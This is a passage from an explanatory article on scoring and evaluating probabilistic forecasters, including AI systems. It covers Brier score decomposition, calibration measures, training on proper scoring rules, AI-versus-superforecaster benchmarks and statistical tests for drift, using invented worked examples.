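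Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers an easier way to read these numbers. Always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.240, and correcting the actual forecasts to 20%, 40% and 90% would have scored 0.170. The information in the forecasts could therefore have improved the score by 0.070, but the forecaster lost 0.007 of that improvement through miscalibration. The same subtraction works for the log score and any other score.

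In the invented log of 400 forecasts at 80%, the uncertainty is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771, the calibration error is 0.03² = 0.0009, and discrimination is zero because there is only one group. The total is 0.178, almost the same as for the invented log of 100. But the 400 forecasts were about easier questions and gave no information beyond the base rate, whereas the 100 gave information about hard questions. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

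Discrimination also depends on what we compare the forecasts with. Murphy's formula uses the overall frequency, which Siegert calls "often a poor choice" because anyone can do better when there is an obvious trend. He scored forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming, using a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts' discrimination was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple rule based on the previous summer's temperature. An AI system that forecasts a steadily rising share price could likewise get credit for the trend.

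### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability, shown on the horizontal axis, and plots how often the events happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Brier published the figures for an early example in 1950, based on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Rain became more common as the forecasts rose, but the forecasters were far too confident at the top of the scale, which Brier advised them to adjust.

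The diagram is easy to draw if a forecaster uses only a few values. If it uses many, such as 71%, 73.5% and 78%, each value may occur only once, so the analyst has to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 70–80%. The diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different diagrams. They had only 86 days of data, so a small shift in a bin's edge could move several forecasts into the next bin and substantially change the observed frequency of rain there.

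One method lets the data choose the bins. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and assumes that events should not become less frequent as the forecast rises. Wherever events are less frequent in one group of forecasts than in the group before it, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. In one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, it merged everything from about 17% to 38% into one group, in which rain fell 12.5% of the time. Two analysts with the same data will get the same diagram. But the assumption can hide a real fault. If a system's 90% forecasts really do fail more often than its 80% forecasts, the diagram will show only a flat line across that range.

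Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will stray from the diagonal by luck. To show how far, an analyst can simulate outcomes for the actual forecasts many times, as if every probability were correct. The range of results forms a band around the diagonal. In the made-up log of 100 forecasts, both the 10% and the 80% groups were ten points off. Luck typically shifts the result for 20 forecasts at 80% by nine points, so that gap is unremarkable. It typically shifts the result for 50 forecasts at 10% by only four points, so that gap is probably not due to luck alone. These bands assume independent outcomes and can be much too narrow when outcomes are correlated.

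AI researchers often summarize calibration with one number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. It is 0.07 for the made-up log and 0.03 for the invented log of 400, but it also depends on the bins. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that too few bins can make the error look too small, while more bins leave fewer cases in each and make the frequencies noisier. Errors can also cancel within a bin, as *Calibrate* (2022) warns. For example, half of the forecasts in a bin might be 72% and come true 88% of the time, while the other half are 88% and come true 72% of the time. The bin's average forecast and its frequency are then both 80%, so its error is zero.

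Language models tend to give round numbers, which complicates binning. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 how confident it was in its answers to a general knowledge test, and most of its replies clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Most bins were nearly empty, and switching from 10 bins to 20 changed the calibration error by as much as 13% of its value. When a system uses only a few values, it is better to give each value its own bin.

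A more basic objection to judging forecasters by calibration error is that the measure is not proper. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly will never repeat a number. Without bins, each forecast forms its own group, with a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so the measured error is at least 0.33. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an error close to zero in a large sample. Bins reduce the problem but do not remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with its average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

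Their alternative splits the forecasts into just two bins at a randomly chosen point. For each bin, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible splitting points. True probabilities give the lowest expected score. In the invented log, all 400 forecasts are 80%, so they always fall into the same bin. They add up to 320, and 308 events happened, so the score is 12²/400² = 0.0009. If every event really had an 80% chance of happening, luck alone would give an average score of 0.0004. A calibration score should therefore be reported alongside the average expected from luck, because even the best possible forecaster does not score zero.

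### What the invented log shows

If each of the 400 events really had an 80% chance and the outcomes were independent, the standard error of the hit rate, its typical variation from luck, would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The actual hit rate of 77% is three points, or 1.5 standard errors, below 80%. Luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Evaluators usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they blame the forecaster, so this one is inconclusive.

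It does not show that the system is well calibrated either, because the same record would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 73% to 81%. If the hit rate stayed at 77%, the evaluator would need about 710 forecasts for the gap to reach two standard errors, and 1,600 for it to reach three.

The Brier score is no stronger evidence of overconfidence than the hit rate, though it may look worse. With 308 forecasts scoring 0.04 and 92 scoring 0.64, the average is 0.178, compared with the 0.16 we would expect if 80% were right. The standard error of this average is 0.012, so the difference is 1.5 standard errors, the same as for the hit rate. The log score, at −0.542 against an expected −0.500, is also off by 1.5 standard errors. When every forecast has the same value, all three measures depend only on the number of hits, so an evaluator who reports them as three signs of overconfidence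 is counting the same evidence three times.

Nearly all of the extra 0.018 comes from more of the events failing to happen, which makes the whole set harder to predict. If the system had said 77% every time, which nobody could have known to do, its score would still have been 0.177. The extra 0.018 therefore doesn't measure how much the system lost by saying 80%.

### Training forecasters on different scores

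Developers also use these scores to train forecasters, and the choice of score affects what the system learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions drawn from the news. Each copy made eight forecasts per question, and training made it more likely to repeat the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the eight. Only the score differed between copies. The five scores were the Brier score, the log score and three other strictly proper rules: the spherical score and Beta(8,8), which put extra weight on errors near 50%, and Beta(2,8), which puts extra weight on errors at low probabilities.

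They then tested the models on 965 other questions. AUC again measures discrimination, with 0.5 for guessing.

| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
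| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five kinds of training improved the Brier score. A constant forecast of 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The trained models' Brier scores are close together, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of two. Much of the benefit of training came from better calibration, and AUC rose only slightly.

In theory, all five rules give the best expected score to the true probabilities. No model reaches those probabilities, though, and the rules penalise the remaining errors differently. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three sources: less bias (forecasts that are less consistently too high or too low), more information about what will happen, and less noise (random variation). Lower bias reduced the Brier score by about 6% relative to the untrained model, whether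 training used the Brier or the log score. In the Brier-trained model, more information reduced it by a further 3.7% and lower noise by 0.4%. In the log-trained model, these reductions were 1.3% and 2.6%. Beta(8,8) training made the forecasts noisier.

Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, since the main experiment had only one run per rule. Answer length also varied, and the model with the longest answers wrote about seven times as much on average as the model with the shortest. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times each for the Brier and log scores, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the advantage in AUC disappeared. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, and one rule still produced more information and the other less noise.

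This pattern could guide the choice of model, because averaging forecasts can remove noise but cannot add much information. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts for each question, the Brier-trained model from the main experiment improved from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained model from 0.165 to 0.163. An operator who can run a model five times per question may therefore prefer the noisier but better-informed model, while one who relies on a single answer has more reason to choose the steadier one.

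## Comparing an AI forecaster with people, markets and other models

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so an evaluator can't judge the invented log's 0.178 without a baseline, which is another forecaster's score on the same questions. The simplest baseline is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Market prices, panels of people and other AI systems are harder to beat.

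### Pairing forecasts on the same questions

Suppose a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also covered the 400 questions in the invented log. It priced 200 of the events at 90%, and 180 of those happened. It priced the other 200 at 64%, and 128 happened. The market's Brier score is 0.160, which is 0.018 better than the AI system's, because its prices separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

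Both forecasters answered the same 400 questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. The evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting standard error is 0.117/√400, or about 0.006, so the market's lead is three standard errors. If the scores had come from separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error would have been 0.016, and luck could easily explain the lead. Pairing reduces the standard error because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared effect.

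Averaging the score differences between two forecasters is a better way to compare them than counting how many questions each one won. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% beats one who says 70% whenever the event happens, and so wins 70% of the questions. But the forecaster who says 70% has the better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.22.

### Adjusting for difficulty

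Two systems released a year apart may have no questions in common, and their raw scores can then rank them in the wrong order. In this made-up example, the market's Brier score is 0.05 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on easy questions | 0.06 (80 questions) | 0.04 (20 questions) |
| Score on hard questions | 0.23 (20 questions) | 0.20 (80 questions) |
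| Raw Brier score | 0.094 | 0.168 |
| Market's score on the same questions | 0.084 | 0.186 |
| Difference from the market | +0.010 | −0.018 |

System B is better on both easy and hard questions, but its raw score is much worse because most of its questions were hard. Comparing each system with the market ranks them correctly.

A difficulty-adjusted Brier score applies this correction to every question. In Murphy's formula, the evaluator subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the forecaster's score, then adds back the average difficulty to keep the results on a familiar scale. If the average difficulty is 0.135, System A gets 0.145 and System B gets 0.117.

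The method needs a good estimate of each question's difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* uses the market's Brier score as that estimate when a question has a market. For other questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. This allows comparisons between forecasters who had no questions in common. If a new system beats GPT-5 by 0.02 on one set of questions, and GPT-5 beats an old system by 0.03 on another, the method puts the new system 0.05 ahead of the old one, which is right only if GPT-5 was equally good on both sets.

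### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks it issues 500 questions that are still open, so their outcomes cannot leak. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket.

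The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported the first results, in which they beat the best models. By early 2026 their lead over the best AI systems was 0.017 in adjusted Brier score. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated this lead with about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

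In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, makes forecasts with several models, and uses another model to produce the final answer. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

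*AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that an AI system matched superforecasters, but its comparison used questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, considered this inconclusive because of possible leakage and small samples. ForecastBench avoids leakage, but in its 2026 comparison the superforecasters and the latest systems answered different questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical link between them, which the Forecasting Research Institute warns becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions.

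### FutureEval and the professionals

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions in its FutureEval tournaments. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", based on their records on the site, and they answered a random third of the questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

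Metaculus chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that only bots answered, then compared them as a team with the Pros on the 99 shared questions. Choosing the bots that did best on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to what happened. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. The bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it doesn't. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

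| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was about a quarter of one percent. The improvement between 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to chance, but the further change by summer could be due to chance (p = 0.784).

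These results are for a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Among individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Counting wins can also mislead. In spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

### Why a small gap does not prove equality

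The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams were equally good. Teams of somewhat different ability could easily produce such a small gap too. The data are compatible with a Pro lead of more than six points or a bot lead of about six.

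A non-significant difference in scores does not show that two forecasters are equally good. In the last quarter of 2024, the Pros' lead of 8.9 points was not significant at the usual 5% level, but they won the next two seasons by about twice as much.

To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an evaluator has to decide how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval for the difference is within that limit. With a limit of five points, the spring result would pass and the summer result would fail. The summer gap was smaller, but the scores varied more from question to question, so the summer result is weaker evidence of equality. The evaluator must set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose five points just because the spring interval ends at 4.87.

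Detecting a small difference takes many questions. If scores varied as they did in spring, a lead of 1.25 points would need about 840 shared questions to reach two standard errors. At 99 questions a season, collecting them would take more than eight seasons.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd out of the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so it trailed most of the committed entrants. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported these standings but called them "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. He works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

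### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the ForecastBench result a week after the result was published. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objected that the human forecasts were two years old and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Its own forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and it cited trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

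The human baseline is the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post complained that comparing this median with one model favours the humans. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts. A new round of human forecasts would replace the old baseline, but people now use AI as well, so the new one may partly measure AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant improved human accuracy by 24–28%.

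Good Judgment also cited FutureEval, where Metaculus had reported that the Pros won every season "by a large margin". Most of that margin has since disappeared in the spring and summer results.

The old human forecasts can also mislead anyone who compares leaderboards from different dates. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted Brier score. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50 before adjustment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed and they still beat the market by 0.0173 in Brier score. Their index fell because the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which the formula adds to everyone's score, had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077. In August Cassi's system had an index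 of 76.6, which was lower than the superforecasters' April figure but a point higher than their figure on the same day.

Difficulty adjustment can also favour whoever gets more hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.07 worse, so forecasters tend to look better against the market on hard questions. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly changed their lead over the market, which went from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

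Another objection is that many of the questions reward looking up data. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve finding figures and calculating base rates. It considers market questions a better test of judgement. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are just as easy to look up, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. But there were only 27 numerical questions, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

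Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat the market on these decisions, citing September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this is only weak evidence that the superforecasters are better, because the probability they gave it was only about 1.1 times the market's.

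### When the question includes the market price

ForecastBench's market questions include a price, so a system can score well by copying it. The superforecasters had the price too. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and says that nobody has established whether the top systems are forecasting independently.

Dominus used ForecastBench's public data to compare 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

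This test compared the forecasters with the price on the forecast deadline, although Dominus describes it as the price they "were handed". The price in the question was ten days old by then, so the test was harsher than that description suggests. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Dominus also compared the 273 entries on the public leaderboard with both prices, without testing for significance. Of these, 239 (88%) did no better than copying the newer price, and 204 (75%) did no better than copying the older one. The conclusion is therefore weaker with the older price but still holds for most entries.

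ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' forecasts were typically less accurate than the price they were given. But these models have no access to news, so this result may not apply to systems that do.

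If the forecast from Cassi's system differs greatly from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score of an earlier version by nearly 0.01, when the system's total gap to the superforecasters was 0.017. Using the price is sensible, but it means the market's traders deserve part of the credit for the score.

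### Many entrants and chance winners

A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to how many systems the benchmark tests: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 527 entries were all exactly as good as the market, about 13 would appear significantly better in a test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate.

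On ForecastBench, most entries were clearly worse than the market, so fewer could have beaten it by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could plausibly have been as good as the market, and that about two of those would look significantly better by luck. The two that did were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to correct for the number of tests. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/527 (about 0.0001), the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters came close to passing.

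Dominus argues that these two deserve a test without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was at the top of the same leaderboard. Luck may have put it there, and a repeat test that includes the same results still counts that luck. Choosing the winner on one set of questions and testing it on another, as FutureEval does, avoids this problem.

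Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. To judge how much of this was skill, we would need to know how many similar systems lost money.

### Testing what a forecaster adds to a price

A system's forecasts can score worse than a market price and still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's score won't reveal this. On a shared set of questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so, as *Beyond Brier* points out, the ranking stays the same.

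A better test is to check whether mixing the system's forecasts with the price improves the price. Let *m* be the market price, *f* the system's forecast, and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). The mixture is *m* + *w*(*f* − *m*), where a weight *w* of 0 ignores the system and a weight of 1 ignores the market. Its Brier score is the average of

((*y* − *m*) − *w*(*f* − *m*))²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the best score:

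*w* = Σ(*f* − *m*)(*y* − *m*) / Σ(*f* − *m*)²

The numerator is positive if the system tends to forecast above the price when the price is too low and below it when the price is too high. If the system copies the price and adds random noise, *w* will be close to zero. If it copies the price exactly, there are no disagreements to test.

Suppose a market prices 400 events at 50%. A system gives 60% to half of them, of which 108 happen, and 40% to the other half, of which 92 happen. The system's Brier score is 0.252, slightly worse than the market's 0.250. The weighted average of the two that scores best gives the system a weight of 0.4, which produces forecasts of 54% and 46% and a score of 0.248. This suggests that the system had useful information but its forecasts were too far from 50%. The result could still be luck, because the standard error of the weight is 0.25 if the outcomes are independent.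 A weight of 0.4 would be two standard errors above zero with about 625 questions.

The same calculation helps interpret GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994. Two well-informed forecasters will agree most of the time, so a high correlation does not prove that one copied the other. The evidence for or against copying comes from the few cases where they disagree.

The evaluator should calculate *w* on one set of questions and test the mixture on later ones, because a mixture with the best weight for past data never does worse on those data than the price alone. The test should use the latest price available when the system made its forecast, which the evaluator should log even if the system did not look it up. If the test uses last week's price but the system could look up today's, copying the newer price will look like forecasting skill. If the test uses a price from after the forecast, that price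 may reflect information that the system had before the market did.

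## Finding out why a hit rate moves

The invented log's overall hit rate of 77% looked acceptable next to forecasts of 80%. But over four successive batches of 100 forecasts, the number of hits fell from 86 to 82, 74 and then 66. For anyone about to act on the system's next forecast, the latest rate of 66% is more relevant than the overall 77%. They also need to know whether the decline came from a worse model, harder questions or bad luck, because the first two need different remedies and the third needs none.

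### Plotting and splitting the record

The evaluator should start by plotting the running hit rate, which covers every forecast so far, and the windowed hit rate, which covers only the most recent forecasts (here, the last 100).

| After forecast | Running hit rate | Hit rate in the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.0% | 86% |
| 200 | 84.0% | 82% |
| 300 | 80.7% | 74% |
| 400 | 77.0% | 66% |

The running rate reacts slowly because it averages each new result with all the old ones. After 300 forecasts it was almost exactly the 80% the system claimed, although the latest batch had already dropped to 74%. The windowed rate reacts faster but is noisier. Its standard error is about four points with a window of 100 and more than nine with a window of 20. Neighbouring points on the windowed curve also share nearly all their forecasts, so even a steady forecaster's curve rises and falls smoothly,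 in what look like good and bad spells. Batches that don't overlap are therefore safer for testing.

Both curves should be ordered by forecast date, not resolution date. Successes are often recorded before failures, so sorting by resolution date can make a steady forecaster appear to get worse.

It also helps to plot the average forecast next to the hit rate. If a system's forecasts drop from 90% to 60% and its hit rate drops by the same amount, its calibration hasn't changed. In the invented log, every forecast is 80%, so the whole decline in the hit rate is a change in calibration.

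Next, the evaluator splits the curves by model version, topic and horizon (the time between the forecast and the deadline). A decline that appears in only one topic, or only in forecasts made six months ahead, narrows the search for a cause. The evaluator should choose the splits before looking at the results, because even if nothing has changed, about one split in 20 will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

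### Testing whether the order matters

If neither the system nor the questions changed, and the outcomes were independent, the 308 hits were equally likely to come in any order. We can test this by shuffling the 400 results, splitting them into four new batches of 100, and measuring how much the batches' hit rates differ. We repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the hit rates differ at least as much as they did in the real batches.

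The usual measure of inequality is chi-square. At the pooled rate we expect 77 hits per batch, and the real batches differ from this by 9, 5, −3 and −11. We add the squares of these differences and divide by the variance of a batch:

χ² = (81 + 25 + 9 + 121) / (100 × 0.77 × 0.23) = 236 / 17.71 = 13.3

The total and three of the batches determine the fourth, so the test has three degrees of freedom, and the statistic would average about 3 by luck alone. Luck alone would give a value of 13.3 or more with a probability of about 0.004, or in about 40 of the 10,000 shuffles, so a value this high points to drift.

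The chi-square value does not depend on the order of the batches, so 66, 86, 74 and 82 would give the same result. A trend test uses the order by fitting a straight line. Here the line falls by 6.8 points per batch, which is 3.6 standard errors from flat (p about 0.0003). This is stronger evidence than the chi-square result only if the evaluator planned to look for a trend. An evaluator who chooses the test after seeing the hit rate decline will overstate the evidence.

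### Separating the version, the world and the questions

Suppose the developer replaced the model after the 200th forecast. The old version got 168 of 200 forecasts right (84%), and the new one got 140 of the next 200 right (70%). The new version may be worse at forecasting, but the world or the questions may also have changed at about the same time.

If the old version is still available, the evaluator can run both versions on the same new questions. If the old version also gets about 70%, the replacement is not the cause. If the old version is no longer available, another forecaster's results on the same questions can serve as a reference. The FutureEval scores that Wilson reports use such a reference, so an easier set of questions is unlikely to explain the bots' gains on the professionals.

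A hit rate can also fall without any change in skill if the share of hard questions rises. Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If a fifth of the questions are hard, its hit rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If three fifths are hard, its hit rate is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%. The same two rates would produce the hit rates in all four batches of the invented log if the share of hard questions rose from 26% to 37%, then 60%, then 83%.

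To check for this, the evaluator calculates separate hit rates for easy and hard questions and weights them by the same mix in both periods. With half of each type, the system above gets 77.5% both times. The shuffling test also works if questions swap places only with others of the same difficulty. If the real batches then look like the shuffled ones, the mix explains the decline. The difficulty labels must come from something known beforehand, such as the topic or a market price, because an evaluator who labels questions "hard" because the system got them wrong can explain away any decline.

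The system is still at fault if it assigned 80% to every question, because it was underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones. The remedy is to correct the forecasts separately for each type of question. Going back to an older version won't fix the problem.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes a similar problem among people who forecast the future of AI. They earned their reputations mainly on technical questions, but politics and the economy now have more influence on how AI develops. In the earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. A hit rate that combines the two types will therefore fall as political questions become more common, even if the forecasters are as good as ever at both.

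### How correlated outcomes can undo the verdict

The shuffling test assumed that the outcomes were independent. Suppose instead that the log contains 20 groups of 20 related questions, with five groups in each batch. One group might be about a single election, for example. If *v* is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group, the number of hits in a group of *m* questions has a variance of

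*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first term comes from the individual results and the second from the pairs. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the variance is 6.7 times what it would be for independent questions. The effective sample size is 400 / 6.7, or about 60.

Chi-square shrinks by the same factor, from 13.3 to about 2, and chance would produce a value at least that large 57% of the time. The trend drops from 3.6 standard errors to 1.4. The standard error of each batch's hit rate grows from about four percentage points to about eleven, so hit rates of 86% and 66% could easily come from a forecaster whose underlying hit rate didn't change.

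A much weaker correlation would also matter. With groups of 20, a correlation of 0.04, which an evaluator could easily overlook, is enough to make the chi-square result non-significant at the 5% level. The trend stays significant until the correlation reaches about 0.13.

The evaluator can estimate the correlation from how much the groups differ within each batch. Comparing groups from different batches would count drift as correlation. Groups of 20 independent questions would typically vary by about two hits around an average of 15.4. With a correlation of 0.3, they would vary by about five, so some groups would be nearly all hits and others close to half misses. Twenty groups give only a rough estimate, but the evaluator doesn't need one if they shuffle whole groups, keeping each group's 20 results together.

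These corrections apply when each group falls within one batch. If the groups were each spread evenly over the four batches, a shared mistake would affect every group equally, and dividing chi-square by 6.7 could hide real drift.

A chi-square of 2 does not show that the system was steady either, because each batch holds only as much information as about 15 independent forecasts, too few to detect even a large decline reliably. The evaluator needs questions about new subjects, because more questions about the same 20 would add almost nothing. Even with 2,000 questions on each subject, the 40,000 forecasts would hold only as much information as about 67 independent ones.

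### Forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, and correlation makes it hard to say how much this counts against them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results in AI:

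| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Something similar happened in 2026 with the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the proof shows that the Navier-Stokes equations,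 which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up".

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many more misses, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 was only 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That survey ended on 20 December 2025, so AI passed the forecast almost as soon as the experts had made it. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of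 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

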